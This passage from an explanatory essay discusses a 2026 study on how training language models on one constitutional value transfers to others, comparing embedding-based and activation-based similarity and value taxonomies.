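Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, came closest to this. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four base models separately on each of 49 of them, using two training methods. They then measured how each model's choices changed on all 66 values, in more than 11,000 scenarios where two values conflict. If a model chose in favour of honesty 40% of the time before training on patience and 70% afterwards, the transfer from patience to honesty would be

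(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

because training closed half of the remaining gap.

The researchers tested whether the similarity between two values predicts this transfer. Similarity between the embeddings of their descriptions barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05, while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Liu and colleagues had already removed near-duplicates, the pairs for which descriptions would probably have helped most, but the difference is still large. This is the clearest evidence so far that grouping values by the meanings of their names, as ValueLex does in part, is a poor guide to how they are connected in a model.

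Liu and colleagues used activations to sort 266 clusters of values from *Values in the Wild* into four groups: attunement (care for users' relationships and emotional growth), rigor, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. To compare taxonomies, they measured how similar the effects of values in the same group were in training, and scored each taxonomy by how many standard deviations it was above random groups of the same sizes. Their own taxonomy scored 2.61. LitmusValues, which has 16 categories based on theories of human values, scored 1.62, and the original grouping from *Values in the Wild*, which is based on the meanings of the values' names, scored 0.95.

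This is a fairly strong justification by use, because a developer who wants to train a model to be patient needs to know what else will change. But the advantage over chance is moderate, and the researchers chose the number of groups themselves. Words also still determine which values enter the analysis, because the researchers computed each direction from examples a model wrote of answers that support or oppose a named value. The method can therefore correct how known values are grouped, but it cannot reveal tendencies that nobody has named.
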